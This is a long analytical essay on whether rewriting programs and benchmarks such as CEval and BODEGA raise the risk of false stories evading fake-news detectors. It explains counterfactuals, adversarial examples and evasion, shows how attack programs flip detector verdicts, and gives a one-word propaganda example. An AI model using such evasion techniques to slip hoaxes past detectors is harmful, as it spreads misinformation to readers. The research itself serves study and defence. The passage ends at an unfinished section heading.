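# Rewriting Text to Evade Fake-News Detectors: Does the Risk Lie in the Methods or in Benchmarking Them?

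## The argument at issue and the background it needs

A fake-news detector is a classifier, a program that sorts texts into classes. It labels a news text as credible or not credible. In counterfactual text generation, a program changes a text as little as it can so that a classifier gives it a different label. Researchers developed the technique mainly to explain and test classifiers, but it might also help a false story evade a fake-news detector.

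Nguyen, Seifert and Schlötterer (2024) raised that possibility about their own work in *CEval*, published in the proceedings of the International Natural Language Generation Conference. CEval is a benchmark, a fixed set of texts, target classifiers and measures for comparing programs of this kind. In their ethics statement, they concede that someone could use the benchmark to pick the best program for producing harmful content, and their only example is evading a fake-news detector. They argue that if a program can manage such evasion and leave the meaning largely intact, "the major risk stems from the counterfactual generation methods" and not from the comparison.

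The authors conclude that the risk lies mainly with the methods, and that the benchmark has a minor share at most, provided that a program can rewrite a story to pass a detector while keeping much the same meaning. This condition matters because a misuser gains nothing if the rewriting that gets a hoax past a detector also stops the text from spreading the hoax. But the condition is not enough to establish the conclusion. Even if evasion works perfectly well, a misuser might have no idea which of many programs to choose until somebody ranked them. The argument also needs a premise about what the ranking adds, which the authors leave unstated.

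They also tested neither half. Their experiments cover film reviews and pairs of short sentences, not news, and the words "if such evasion would actually be possible" express a doubt rather than a finding. They say that none of the methods they compared came with a declared ethical concern. If the major risk does lie in the methods, their inventors had not discussed it either.

The authors then released all their source code, arguing that a benchmark should be "as open, fair, transparent and reproducible as possible". Anyone who downloads CEval therefore gets the methods as well as the evaluation, which blurs the distinction between the two that their argument relies on.

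### Classifiers, scores and thresholds

In *Fake News Theories*, Cao, Metzger and Zafarani (2026) represent a detector as a function that takes a list of numbers describing an article and returns 1 for true or 0 for fake. Training adjusts the function until its answers match, as closely as possible, the labels people have given to a set of example articles.

A detector usually turns the list of numbers into a score, often between 0 and 1, for how strongly the text resembles one of the classes, then compares the score with a threshold to choose the label. Let *s*(*x*) be the score a detector gives to text *x*, with high values meaning "fake", and let *t* be the threshold. The detector flags *x* when *s*(*x*) ≥ *t*. Evasion then means finding a text *x*′ with *s*(*x*′) < *t* that still makes the false claim *x* made. Anyone with access to the detector can check the inequality instantly, but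 whether *x*′ still makes the claim depends on what the two texts say, which the score doesn't measure.

A classifier's label doesn't show how close the score was to the decision threshold. Nguyen and colleagues contrast a review that simply calls a film terrible with one that likes the look of the film but finds its plot confusing. Both are negative, but the second should score much closer to the threshold, which is 0.5 in their work. The score is also not a reliable estimate of the probability that the label is correct. Their film-review classifier was wrong on about one review in ten, yet it gave most of the rewritten reviews scores close to 0 or 1, which they attribute to overconfidence.

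The operator of a detector does not have to set its threshold at 0.5. Suppose a platform screens 100,000 articles, 1,000 of them false, with a detector that wrongly flags 5 per cent of the true ones. It will flag 4,950 true articles and catch at most 1,000 false ones. Most operators would want a higher threshold. Raising it flags fewer true articles but lets more false ones through, and the score of a flagged story then does not have to fall as far for the story to pass.

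### What fake-news detectors examine

Researchers classify fake-news detectors in slightly different ways, but most detectors work from the text alone, from outside sources, or from the way a story spreads. *Performance Consistency of Learning Methods for Information Retrieval Tasks* (2025) also uses this three-way division.

The text-only detectors that matter most here are style-based, meaning they judge a text by its wording and tone and don't check its facts. Cao and colleagues argue that true news is written more to inform people, whereas fake news is written mainly to attract attention and persuade, for money or political gain. They collect theories from psychology and communication research which predict, for instance, that fake news will contain more intense language, more negative emotion and less sourcing. They measure sourcing by counting such things as quotations, dates and links.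 The count doesn't measure whether any of those sources support the story, so a false story can get the same count as an accurate one. The whole style-based approach has this limit.

An evidence-based detector compares a claim with evidence, either supplied to it or retrieved by it, to determine whether the evidence supports or contradicts the claim. This is much closer to what a human fact-checker does, and it has the same difficulty with breaking news, so it often cannot help a platform that must decide the same day. According to *Towards Real-Time Fake News Detection under Evidence Scarcity* (2025), reliable sources on an emerging event often do not exist yet, and most fact-checking systems then label the claim unverifiable.

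Detectors that use social context look at who shares a story, how it spreads and what people write underneath it. They need data about users and their connections, which collections of plain articles lack. Cao and colleagues could not test their network theories for this reason. These detectors also need time, because a story may have hardly any comments in its first hours. *Ahead of the Spread* (2026) describes methods that fill this gap with comments simulated by a language model.

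Newer systems are harder to place in these categories. *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) surveys detectors that prompt a large language model for a verdict, and others in which models split a claim into parts, search for evidence on each and combine the results. A model prompted for a verdict may draw on stored knowledge, tone or both, and it is hard to tell which from the outside.

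The kind of detector matters to the CEval argument because rewriting threatens some kinds more than others. A style-based detector relies entirely on wording, which is exactly what a rewriting program changes, and *Ahead of the Spread* treats restyling by language models as a known weakness of such detectors. An evidence-based detector still faces the same false claim after a rewrite, and the same contrary evidence is still available, although Wei and colleagues report work in which rewording a claim misdirects the search for that evidence. Other detectors use records of who shared a story, which are not part of its text. The condition in the argument is therefore probably easiest to meet for style-based detectors, and a result against one of them should not be treated as a result against fake-news detection in general.

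### Detectors of AI-written text answer a different question

Press reports and even research papers often conflate fake-news detection with the detection of AI-written text. Fake-news detection is used to determine whether a text is true, while AI-text detection is used to determine where it came from. Zhou and Zhan (2026) illustrate the difference in *CrisisFake*: a person can post a false rumour, an AI system can accurately repeat an official warning, and a disaster victim may use a language model to fix the grammar of a genuine call for help.

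The confusion between machine-written and fake news goes back to at least 2019, when the makers of Grover, a language model for news, paired it with what they called a neural fake news detector. *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News* (2019) explains that this detector decided whether a machine had written the article. Four years later, *Adapting Fake News Detection to the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) objected to studies that still counted every machine-written text as fake, whatever it said. More recent datasets treat the two questions separately. For *Rethinking Multimodal Fake News Detection in the Generative AI Era*, Shen, Qin and colleagues (2026) collected 15,154 Chinese news posts and labeled each one both for truth and for whether it contains generated material. All four combinations occur.

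People, too, judge origin and truthfulness with unequal accuracy. In *Interrupting the Chain*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) asked 504 participants to rate news fragments on two sliders, one for human or machine origin and one for real or fake. The midpoint of each slider was the cutoff between verdicts. Participants recognised 58.4 per cent of the AI-written material and 68.1 per cent of the fake material. The gap was wider for truthful AI-written text, where they judged origin correctly 44.6 per cent of the time, which is below chance, and truthfulness correctly 65.8 per cent of the time.

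The large literature on disguising machine-written text is about hiding a text's origin, so it does not prove that fake news can evade fake-news detectors. Making an AI-written essay look human has no effect on whether its claims are true. Nor could a platform fix a weak fake-news detector by adding an AI-text detector, even a good one, because it would also flag accurate posts written by AI. Good AI-text detectors are scarce in any case, at least for short posts. When Zhou and Zhan set thresholds to keep false alarms rare, the best of the fourteen off-the-shelf configurations they compared caught 3.6 per cent of AI-written disaster posts. Those configurations could barely distinguish AI-written posts from human-written ones at any threshold, so the figure is an extreme example of how many AI-written posts a strict threshold can miss.

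### Why people build and compare programs that change text

The rewriting methods were originally meant to explain classifiers' decisions. A classifier built on a large neural network outputs a label without reasons, and one way to find the reasons is to see which changes to the text would change the label. If changing two words in a review switches its label from negative to positive, those words mattered to the classification.

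The same technique can reveal a detector's faults. If a detector stops flagging a story when one city's name replaces another, its developers know that it has learned something about cities that it should not have. *Guiding LLMs to Generate High-Fidelity and High-Quality Counterfactual Explanations for Text Classification* (Nguyen, Seifert and Schlötterer, 2025) lists biases against minorities and reliance on accidental patterns in the training data among the faults that such examples can expose. It also reports that adding rewritten texts to a classifier's training data made the classifier more robust. Writing the examples by hand is slow. *A Survey on Natural Language Counterfactual Generation* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) cites a project in which each one took four to five minutes and cost about 80 cents. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to generate them with programs, and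 the survey covers 66 studies.

Before CEval, it was close to impossible to work out which of the methods in these many studies were any good. The makers of one program, MICE, had tested it on film reviews, reading-comprehension questions and newsgroup posts, and had compared it only with variants of itself. The makers of another, CF-GAN, had used different texts, measures and rivals. CEval tested four programs and two groups of human editors on the same texts, with the same classifiers and measures. Some of the measures record whether the label changed and how much of the text did, and others record how well the result reads. A year later, its developers used it as benchmarks are meant to be used, to show that their newer methods improved on older ones.

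A small change to a text that reverses a detector's verdict reveals a flaw for defenders to fix, but someone with a hoax to spread may see the same change as a way to evade the detector.

### Dual use

Research made for a beneficial purpose that can also serve a harmful one is usually called dual use. Definitions of the term vary in breadth. The European Union applies it to goods, software and technology with both civilian and military applications, which hardly fits a benchmark of film reviews. For language research, *Thorny Roses* (Kaffee, Arora and colleagues, 2023) defines it as the "malicious reuse" of research products whose makers meant no harm, and excludes harms that nobody intended. Van Miltenburg (2025), in *Dual use issues in the field of Natural Language Generation*, prefers an older and broader definition that includes any unintended consequence that hurts people. The scenario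 in the CEval statement meets even the narrower definition in *Thorny Roses*, because it involves a person deliberately using an explanation tool to deceive.

Van Miltenburg surveyed the research community whose main conference published CEval, and large-scale disinformation was among the harms that his 23 respondents named. One respondent called the question ridiculous because matches, hammers and kitchen sinks have harmful uses too. Van Miltenburg answers that academics are paid to acquire and share knowledge, so they ought to think about its effects. That seems right, but the respondent has a point. Almost anything qualifies as dual use, so agreeing that two publications are dual use does not help us judge which is more dangerous. That judgment requires the notion of uplift, which is how much more a misuser can achieve with a given publication than without it.

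Expert opinion is a poor substitute. Kaffee and colleagues asked language researchers to score, from 1 to 5, how open to misuse their own tasks were. Text generation averaged 3.8, and resources and evaluation, the area that includes benchmarks, averaged 3.1. These scores give CEval's argument little support, because counterfactual programs also belong to interpretability, which averaged 3.0. With only 48 complete responses spread over many areas, differences this small also mean little.

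Settling the matter requires evidence on whether programs can get a false story past a detector with the falsehood intact. That evidence must cover text other than film reviews and the kinds of detector that platforms might really use. If programs can do this, the missing premise becomes relevant, and the question is how much a misuser could learn from a published comparison that a few afternoons of trial and error would not reveal. If the methods and the comparison both contribute to the risk, the remaining question is how responsibility divides among those who invent a method, those who rank it and release the code, and the person who uses it to deceive.

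## Counterfactuals, adversarial examples and paraphrases

The condition in the CEval argument concerns meaning, but most terms researchers use for rewritten texts describe how much of the wording changed and how the classifier responded. The amount of rewording is a poor guide to meaning, since adding "not" can reverse a sentence and a careful paraphrase can change nearly every word without changing what the sentence means. Nguyen and colleagues count adversarial attacks as counterfactuals too, because their definition requires only a minimal change that alters the classifier's prediction. That definition suits a comparison of programs that flip labels, but it is less helpful for judging misuse, because a correction of a hoax and a disguised copy of the hoax can both meet it.

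### Verdicts, true labels and claims

Let *f*(*x*) be the detector's verdict on a text *x*, either fake or credible. Let *t*(*x*) be the true label (*t* no longer stands for a threshold), and let *c*(*x*) be the set of claims the text makes. A program rewrites *x* as *x*′.

The text *x*′ is a counterfactual of *x* if *f*(*x*′) ≠ *f*(*x*) and the two texts differ only slightly. This definition doesn't depend on the true label or on what the texts claim. Researchers disagree about how small the difference must be. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, accepts only the closest input that gets a different verdict, because a looser rule lets in irrelevant changes. For example, if a bank tells a rejected applicant that she would have got the loan with a higher income and as a man, she will conclude that her sex counted against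 her, even if the higher income alone would have been enough. Leemann, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Non-Adversarial Algorithmic Recourse*, accept any input within a fixed distance of the original that gets a different verdict. Their rule fits text better, since no program can search every possible wording for the closest one.

An adversarial example flips the verdict while the true label stays the same: *f*(*x*′) ≠ *f*(*x*) and *t*(*x*′) = *t*(*x*). Freiesleben and Leemann and colleagues instead require the classifier to be wrong about the new input, so that *f*(*x*′) ≠ *t*(*x*′). If there are only two labels and the classifier was right about the original, the two conditions are equivalent, because a flipped verdict is then wrong exactly when the true label has not changed. They differ when the classifier was wrong about the original. Suppose a detector flags an accurate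 story as fake and the newspaper rewords the story until it passes. The verdict has flipped and the true label has stayed the same, but the detector is now right, so nobody would call the rewording an attack.

Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion (2023) present BODEGA, a benchmark of attacks on credibility classifiers, in *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment*. What they call a targeted attack must start from non-credible text that the classifier had correctly flagged. They also point out a difficulty that image researchers mostly avoid. Adding invisible noise to a photograph clearly doesn't change its true label, but text has no equivalent, so anyone who claims that the label has stayed the same has to show it.

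A paraphrase keeps the claims, *c*(*x*′) = *c*(*x*), whether or not the detector's output changes. An evasion is a paraphrase that changes the output for a fake story from "fake" to "credible": *f*(*x*) and *t*(*x*) are both "fake", *f*(*x*′) is "credible", and *c*(*x*′) = *c*(*x*). This definition doesn't limit how many words change, so some evasions may rewrite too much to count as counterfactuals. A misuser has no particular reason to keep the edits small as long as the claims stay the same.

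### One false headline

Suppose a city council has closed one of its nine libraries for repairs, and a detector correctly flags the headline "Council closes all nine city libraries". Someone then edits the headline until the detector labels it credible.

| Version | Headline | Same claims? | True label | What the new text is, if the detector now labels it credible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected | Council closes one of nine city libraries | No | Credible | A counterfactual, and the detector is right |
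| Reworded | Council shuts all nine city libraries | Yes | Fake | A counterfactual, an adversarial example and a paraphrase, hence an evasion |
| Changed to another falsehood | Council closes eight of nine city libraries | No | Fake | A counterfactual and an adversarial example, but not a paraphrase |
| Softened | Council said to be rethinking city libraries | No, weaker | Credible, or none | A counterfactual; whether it is also adversarial may have no answer |

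A good counterfactual for a fact-checker corrects the false claim. One of BODEGA's fact-checking examples pairs the claim that David Bowie only sold records in Jamaica with an encyclopedia passage that puts his sales at 140 million worldwide. If the claim is changed to say that Bowie sold records around the world, a detector that really compares it with the passage should change its verdict. This change is an excellent explanation because it shows exactly which part of the claim was wrong, but it doesn't help anyone who wants people to believe the original claim.

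With a style-based detector, the same program can produce a different result. The verdict now depends on tone, so the smallest edit that changes it may be to calm the wording and keep the false claim that nine libraries closed. The program's goal is the same in both cases, and whether it produces a correction or a disguise depends largely on what the detector responds to.

The "eight of nine" headline falls outside the strict definition of evasion because it makes a different false claim, though that may not matter to someone who only wants to anger library users. The softened version is harder to judge. Taken literally, it claims almost nothing, and Freiesleben notes that some inputs have no true label. His definition excludes such inputs from adversarial examples, yet a reader who already suspects the council may take the softened headline as confirmation. The data behind BODEGA's fact-checking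 task had a third label for claims that the evidence could neither support nor refute. Przybyła and colleagues dropped those claims so that every task would have two classes, which leaves no suitable class for vague texts like this one.

The reworded headline may still be flagged. *Natural Example-Based Explainability*, a 2023 survey of explanation methods, calls a changed input that gets the same verdict as before a "semi-factual". Ideally for the defender, a false story stays flagged however it is reworded.

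### Why evasion requires a mistaken detector

Assume that the true label depends only on the claims, so that *t*(*x*) = *g*(*c*(*x*)) for some function *g*. Assume also that the detector is always right, so that *f* = *t*. If *x*′ is a paraphrase of *x*, then

*f*(*x*′) = *t*(*x*′) = *g*(*c*(*x*′)) = *g*(*c*(*x*)) = *t*(*x*) = *f*(*x*).

A perfect detector would give the same claims the same verdict, so a rewrite that keeps the claims could not evade it. When such a rewrite does evade a detector, the detector is wrong about the new text, which still deserves the label "fake" because its claims have not changed. A perfect detector would also stop the "eight of nine" headline, since it is still false.

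Freiesleben makes a version of this argument about images. A classifier that never misclassifies a handwritten digit still has counterfactuals, because some picture of a 9 is closest to a given picture of a 3. It has no adversarial examples, however, because those require a misclassification. Leemann and colleagues draw the same conclusion about loan decisions.

The risk can therefore lie in the detector as well as in the rewriting methods and the benchmark, the two sources that the CEval statement compares. A more accurate detector leaves fewer evasions to find, whichever program people use and however they chose it.

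A detector can be very accurate on ordinary articles and still be easy to fool, because a rewriting program searches for wordings that change the verdict. According to Freiesleben, image classifiers have this weakness because their training data cover a tiny part of the possible inputs, so a search for a nearby input with a different verdict tends to end at one the classifier hasn't learned to handle. The same probably holds for text, where the number of possible wordings is also enormous.

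Leemann and colleagues tested whether better classifiers give fewer adversarial results, using tabular data on law-school admissions, credit, home loans and reoffending. They simulated expert judgement with a simple vote among similar past cases. Training classifiers on data with a quarter of the labels wrong reduced accuracy by only 1.5 to 5 per cent, but the changes that flipped the classifier's decision became less likely to convince the simulated experts. This held across datasets and methods. Training the classifier to withstand attacks helped a good deal on the law-school data and less elsewhere. None of this involved news, and a vote among similar cases is a crude substitute for an expert. But the effect is in the direction expected from the proof, and it suggests that improving a detector can help even if it remains imperfect.

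CEval also contains some evidence of classifier error in the opposite direction from evasion, where *t* changes and *f* does not. Experts and paid volunteers rewrote film reviews to reverse their sentiment, but the classifier changed its verdict on only 81 per cent of the experts' rewrites and 85 per cent of the volunteers'. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the classifier, since people should be able to turn a negative review into a positive one.

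### When the label depends on more than the claims

The weak point of the proof is its assumption about *t*, although this is nearly right for fact-checking. The true label also depends on the date, because the council might close the other eight libraries next year, and in practice it depends on the evidence supplied. BODEGA lets an attacker alter both the claim and the evidence, on the grounds that a real attacker could influence both to some degree. If someone doctors the evidence until it supports the claim, a detector that changes its verdict has classified the altered pair correctly, and the mistake was to trust the evidence.

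BODEGA's other three tasks use different kinds of labels. Its propaganda data come from 371 newspaper articles in which professional annotators marked 14 techniques, such as flag-waving, and a sentence counts as non-credible if it contains any of them. Przybyła and colleagues acknowledge that these techniques don't necessarily imply falsehood. Suppose an editor removes the flag-waving from a sentence but keeps its claims, and the detector's verdict changes from non-credible to credible. Both verdicts are right, because the edited sentence no longer uses the technique. If the claims were false, the detector has let a false sentence through, but it never checked facts, and the fault lies with whoever relied on it to do so.

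For hyperpartisan news, an article counts as non-credible if journalists rated its publisher as hyperpartisan overall. Editing an article does not change its publisher. If a program turned a slanted report into a fair one and the classifier then labelled it credible, the benchmark would still count the classifier as fooled, although BODEGA's similarity measures would lower the program's score for changing so much. Rumours are defined by the lack of a reliable source, and some turn out to be true.

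One of the attacks that Przybyła and colleagues describe shows that an adversarial example may not be a strict paraphrase. The original sentence defended the Trump administration's firmness towards Russia and mentioned "the hysteria of the left". The classifier labelled it propaganda with about 95 per cent confidence. After trying 26 versions, the attack program replaced the first word, and the classifier then labelled the sentence free of propaganda, with about 55 per cent confidence. The loaded phrase was still there, so the true label had presumably not changed, which makes the new sentence an adversarial example. But the replacement turned a contrast into something closer to a reason. Przybyła and colleagues fairly count this as a small change of meaning, though a strict reader would not call the new sentence a paraphrase.

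So a successful attack on a classifier of propaganda or partisanship demonstrates evasion only if the text made a false claim before the attack and still makes it afterwards.

### How the programs produce their rewrites

Nguyen and colleagues sort the programs into three classes, which differ in how they select edits and how much information about the classifier they need.

Mask-and-refill programs blank out the words that seem to matter most to the classifier's decision, and a language model then fills the gaps with words that suit the desired label. MICE selects the words by measuring how strongly each one affects the score, which requires full access to the classifier's internals, and then searches for the smallest number of blanks needed to change the label. CREST trains a separate model to select the words. In the CEval experiments, it checked its drafts against its own classifier, and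 Nguyen and colleagues then measured how often the target classifier gave the same label. CREST could therefore work without access to the target, although their appendix lists it among the programs with access.

Other programs learn a probability distribution over possible wordings, adjusted so that likely wordings receive the desired label, and then draw samples from it. CEval's example of this class is GBDA, which comes from research on attacks. Nguyen and colleagues thought it comparable with explanation tools because its training also rewards fluent text and similarity to the original. GBDA needs access to the classifier's internal workings to learn the distribution.

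The newest class consists of large language models prompted to change a text so that a different label becomes correct. They need no access to the classifier. Nguyen and colleagues considered twelve programs for the benchmark, of which only CORE, DISCO and FLARE worked without access, and all three were prompted models. They preferred programs with access where available, because they thought the others worked at a disadvantage, and added Llama 2 with a simple prompt as a baseline. More recent programs of this class work in several rounds. *iFlip* (2026) refines its drafts using feedback, and one method it is compared with uses only the model's own criticism of its drafts.

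A method's access to the classifier affects the kind of text it produces. A prompted model that knows nothing about the classifier can only make the text deserve the other label, as a human editor would. A program guided by the classifier's internals can exploit anything the classifier responds to, sensible or not. For example, one very short review in CEval calls a film terrible and "pure trash". The human editors and Llama 2 replaced the insults with praise, which changed the sentiment. GBDA replaced "terrible" with "complicated" and changed how many years ago the reviewer had seen the film, and the classifier still labelled the result positive. This is only one example, but it fits the pattern in CEval, where the programs with direct access flipped more labels and wrote worse text.

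Both approaches have drawbacks for someone who wants to misuse them. Przybyła and colleagues argue that platforms rarely share their detectors and probably update them often, so outsiders usually lack the access needed by the programs that exploit a classifier's quirks most directly. Anyone can prompt a language model, but a model instructed to reverse the label of a false story tends to correct the story. It can be instructed to reword the story instead, but it then has no direct way to determine how the detector will classify the result.

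CEval does not record which of these things has happened, because none of its measures covers *t* or *c*. *Truth or Twist?* (2025) did ask people to label rewritten texts, 45 from each of three collections, one of which consists of news articles sorted by topic. The instructions let participants choose several labels for a text, which was sensible because a heavily edited text may have no single true label.

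### Do explanations and attacks differ in kind?

If a counterfactual explanation and an adversarial example are the same thing, then a benchmark of explanation tools is also a benchmark of attack tools. Philosophers and computer scientists have argued about whether they are the same since 2017, when Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed using counterfactuals to explain automated decisions. Their idea comes from the philosopher David Lewis, who held that "if S had been the case, Q would have been" is true when Q holds in the possible world most like ours in which S is the case. For example, a bank might tell a rejected applicant who earns £30,000 that they would have got the loan if they had earned £45,000.

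Programs for both purposes typically look for the *x*′ that minimises

*d*(*x*, *x*′) + λ · *d*′(*f*(*x*′), *y*),

where *y* is the desired verdict. The first term penalises changes to the input, the second penalises missing the desired verdict, and the number λ sets how much one counts against the other. Wachter and her colleagues conceded that an adversarial example is "a counterfactual by a different name", but they saw two remaining differences. Research on attacks used unsuitable measures of distance, spreading tiny changes over many features, and its examples did not describe possible worlds.

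Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, reject both ways of separating counterfactual explanations from adversarial examples. Changing a single pixel can fool many image classifiers, so confining the change to one place does not make it an explanation. Adversarial images also still work after being printed and photographed, so they can occur in the real world. Browne and Swift argue that the two are formally equivalent and differ only in the meaning of what is changed, because an explanation has to refer to something people understand, such as a higher income, rather than the redness of one pixel.

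Freiesleben replies that the perfect classifier described above can have counterfactuals but no adversarial examples, so the two cannot be the same kind of object. He also finds attacks on data that people understand. A loan applicant might get her loan by claiming two more pets than she has, which is a meaningful change but still a trick. The one-word edit to the propaganda sentence supports him, because it changed an ordinary English word and was still an attack. Whether the input is meaningful may determine how good an explanation is, but it doesn't distinguish explanations from attacks.

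Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, compared the algorithms themselves. Suppose that near *x* the classifier's score is roughly linear, *s*(*x*) = *w*·*x* + *b*. The shortest step that brings the score to a target value *k* runs straight along *w*:

δ = (*k* − *s*(*x*)) *w* / ‖*w*‖².

Any other direction wastes part of the step on changes that don't affect the score. Pawelczyk and colleagues prove that, under certain settings, a standard explanation method and two well-known attacks all take this step. In experiments on income and criminal-justice data, they ranked features by how much each program changed them. When explanation and attack programs were built on the same principle, the correlation between their rankings averaged 0.90 to 1.00. For programs built on different principles, it fell as low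 as 0.63. The researchers end by asking how a decision maker could tell an attack from an explanation.

This doesn't refute Freiesleben, because he distinguishes the outputs and they compare the procedures. The formula that both kinds of program minimise does not include the true label. Leemann and colleagues' findings fit this reading well. They ran three explanation methods and three attacks and checked which outputs changed the simulated experts' decision as well as the classifier's. One explanation method and one attack usually did best, and the other two attacks often beat the standard explanation method, so a program's origin in research on attacks poorly predicted whether its output was an attack.

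*Counterfactual Training* (Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues, 2026) treats half-finished counterfactuals as adversarial examples if no single feature has moved by more than a fixed amount, and explicitly does not use Freiesleben's criterion of misclassification. This is practical for numerical data, where a small enough change rarely affects the true label and nobody has to establish what that label is. It would not work for headlines, where changing a single word, such as "one" to "nine" in the story about the libraries, can change whether the story is true.

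Freiesleben's distinction is more useful for judging misuse, but it must also take the text's claims into account, as the "eight of nine" headline shows. It also implies that calling a program an explanation tool does not make it safe. None of the programs in CEval checks whether a false claim survives the rewrite, so someone who misused one on a hoax would have to read the result to find out whether it was still the same hoax.

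## What it takes to keep the meaning, and how it is measured

Nguyen and colleagues require that rewriting not cause a "drastic change of the semantics", but they did not define that phrase. Their condition could require the new text to make the same claims, to have the same effect on readers, or merely to deserve the same true label. A rewrite often meets one of these standards but fails another, so a published figure for how often rewriting keeps the meaning depends heavily on which standard the researchers used.

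### Same claim, same effect or same label

Much of the research on attacks uses the label to judge whether a rewrite keeps the original's meaning. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, call an altered text valid if people still put it in the original's class. That works for the film and business reviews they studied, because the classes are positive and negative, and sentiment is most of what a review has to convey. But the class "fake" covers many unrelated claims, so a program could replace a hoax about vaccines with one about bridges without changing the label.

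Suppose a program changes the year in a claim from 1990 to 1991. Strictly, this makes it a different claim, though few readers would care. Whether its true-or-false label also changes depends on whether the original claim was true. If a film came out in 1990, the edited claim that it came out in 1991 is false. But if a mayor never took a bribe, the story that he took one is false with either year. Because there are many more ways to be wrong than right, changing a detail usually makes a true claim false but rarely makes a false one true.

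Adding a hedge, as in "the mayor may have taken a bribe", changes a claim differently. Like the softened library headline, the hedged claim may no longer have a clear true label, but it may affect a suspicious reader in much the same way. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a claim's scope, which is how many situations it covers, from its strength, which is how firmly it commits to them. The hedge lowers the claim's strength without changing its scope.

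In the propaganda sentence from BODEGA, the attack program changed "Despite the hysteria of the left" to "Given the hysteria of the left". The new sentence keeps its label but fails the strict test of identical claims. It probably has the same effect on readers too, because it still gives the impression that the left is hysterical and the Trump administration is firm with Russia, so it would be odd to call the change drastic.

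The CEval condition makes most sense if it requires the false claim a story was written to spread to survive, but allows incidental details to change. This is looser than the earlier definition of evasion, which requires every claim to stay the same. The strict definition is easier to apply consistently because nobody has to decide which details are incidental, but it misses some rewrites that would still serve a misuser's purpose.

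### How BODEGA scores a rewrite

BODEGA gives every rewrite a score between 0 and 1:

BODEGA score = confusion × semantic similarity × character similarity.

Confusion is 1 if the rewrite changes the detector's verdict and 0 if it does not, so its average over many texts is the flip rate. A rewrite that does not change the verdict scores 0, however faithful it is.

BODEGA measures semantic similarity with BLEURT, a language model that rates how closely one sentence matches another in meaning. Its developers built it to evaluate machine-written text such as translations, and trained it partly on artificial sentence pairs that include contradictions, so its score should fall when somebody inserts a "not". Because BLEURT works on single sentences, BODEGA handles longer texts by matching each sentence with its closest counterpart in the other version and averaging the ratings. For fact-checking,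 it averages one rating for the claim and one for the evidence.

Character similarity depends on the Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of single characters that one must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other:

character similarity = 1 − distance / length of the longer text.

For example, the false headline "Council closes all nine city libraries" has 38 characters. Replacing "closes" with "shuts" takes five single-character edits, so the character similarity is 1 − 5/38 = 0.87. If BLEURT rates the pair at 0.90 (an invented figure) and the detector changes its verdict, the BODEGA score is 1 × 0.90 × 0.87 = 0.78.

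Replacing "nine" with "five" instead takes only two edits, so the character similarity rises to 0.95 even though the headline makes a different claim. Changing one digit of a year in a 60-character claim gives a similarity of 1 − 1/60 ≈ 0.98. Przybyła and colleagues included character similarity to reward changes that a reader would hardly notice, and they rely on BLEURT to detect changes in meaning.

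A wrong number lowers BLEURT's rating, but probably not by much. In *DEMETR*, Karpinska, Raj and colleagues (2022) planted 35 kinds of error in translated sentences and tested 14 automatic measures on them. The version of BLEURT that BODEGA uses rated the better translation above one with a critical error, a class that includes wrong numbers, almost 99 per cent of the time. But across the measures based on trained language models, including BLEURT, a wrong number lowered the rating by only 0.4 to 7 per cent as much as an empty translation did. Repeating a word four times, which doesn't mislead readers, lowered it by 9 to 72 per cent as much. BODEGA multiplies the ratings, so a small fall, even a consistent one, has little effect on the score.

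Averaging the scores across sentences further reduces the penalty for changing the meaning. If BLEURT rates a claim with a changed year at 0.80 and the untouched evidence at 1, the semantic similarity is 0.90. Replacing the one sentence that matters in a forty-sentence article with nonsense lowers the semantic similarity by at most a fortieth, to about 0.975.

The BODEGA score can also be too low. A hoax retold in new words, with every claim kept, has low character similarity to the original and therefore gets a low score, even though it may evade the detector very well. This has become a bigger problem now that language models can reword a whole article on request.

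Przybyła and colleagues say they assume that a text very similar to the original keeps its label. Without this assumption, they say, people would have to relabel every rewrite by hand. Other researchers usually set a minimum similarity and count the rewrites above it that change the detector's verdict, but nobody knows where the minimum should be. Przybyła and colleagues ask how many words one can swap in a real news piece before it loses its credibility. They tried two other measures of similarity and found that no measure was clearly best. Weighting the three factors differently for each kind of text might help, but researchers would first have to study which changes people accept.

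### Eighty high-scoring rewrites

To check whether a high score means what it should, Przybyła and colleagues read the 20 highest-scoring rewrites from each of BODEGA's four tasks. All 80 came from a relatively strong attack program working against a relatively weak detector. They judged that 66 of them, or 82.5 per cent, had kept the meaning. The others had changed it substantially:

| Task | Large changes of meaning among the top 20 rewrites |
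|---|---|
| Propaganda | 0 |
| Partisan news | 1 |
| Fact-checking | 5 |
| Rumours | 8 |

The differences between tasks make sense. The propaganda detector seems to respond to style, so swapping in a synonym can change its classification, and half of the propaganda rewrites kept the original meaning exactly. A partisan article repeats its point, so changing one sentence has little effect on its meaning. But a rumour thread often states its news only once, in the opening post, and the replies wander off the subject. Changing a word or two in that post can change what the whole thread is about.

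Fact-checking claims are short and full of names and numbers, so a small edit can make a true claim false. One rewrite changed the year in "Hannah and Her Sisters is an American 1986 film" to 1987, while the evidence beside it still gave 1986. A detector that accepted the original and rejected the rewrite would be right both times, but BODEGA would count the changed verdict as a successful attack.

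The 82.5 per cent includes some rewrites that changed the meaning. Przybyła and colleagues called a change large if the original credibility label might no longer apply, and they counted smaller changes as success. By the stricter standard of identical claims, the share is lower. In 45 of the 80 rewrites (56 per cent), the text either meant exactly the same or contained only slips of typing or grammar. Another 15 had larger changes, but only in a few sentences that the researchers considered unimportant within a longer text. One of these, an article about the Syrian army's capture of Aleppo, said that "south Aleppo", rather than "east Aleppo", was back under government control. This changes a fact in the opening sentence, but the article still reports a government victory.

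These were also the best-scoring rewrites, so the average successful rewrite probably did worse. The set could include accurate texts that the detector rejected only once they were rewritten, which are of no use to someone spreading a hoax.

### The InCrediblAE contest

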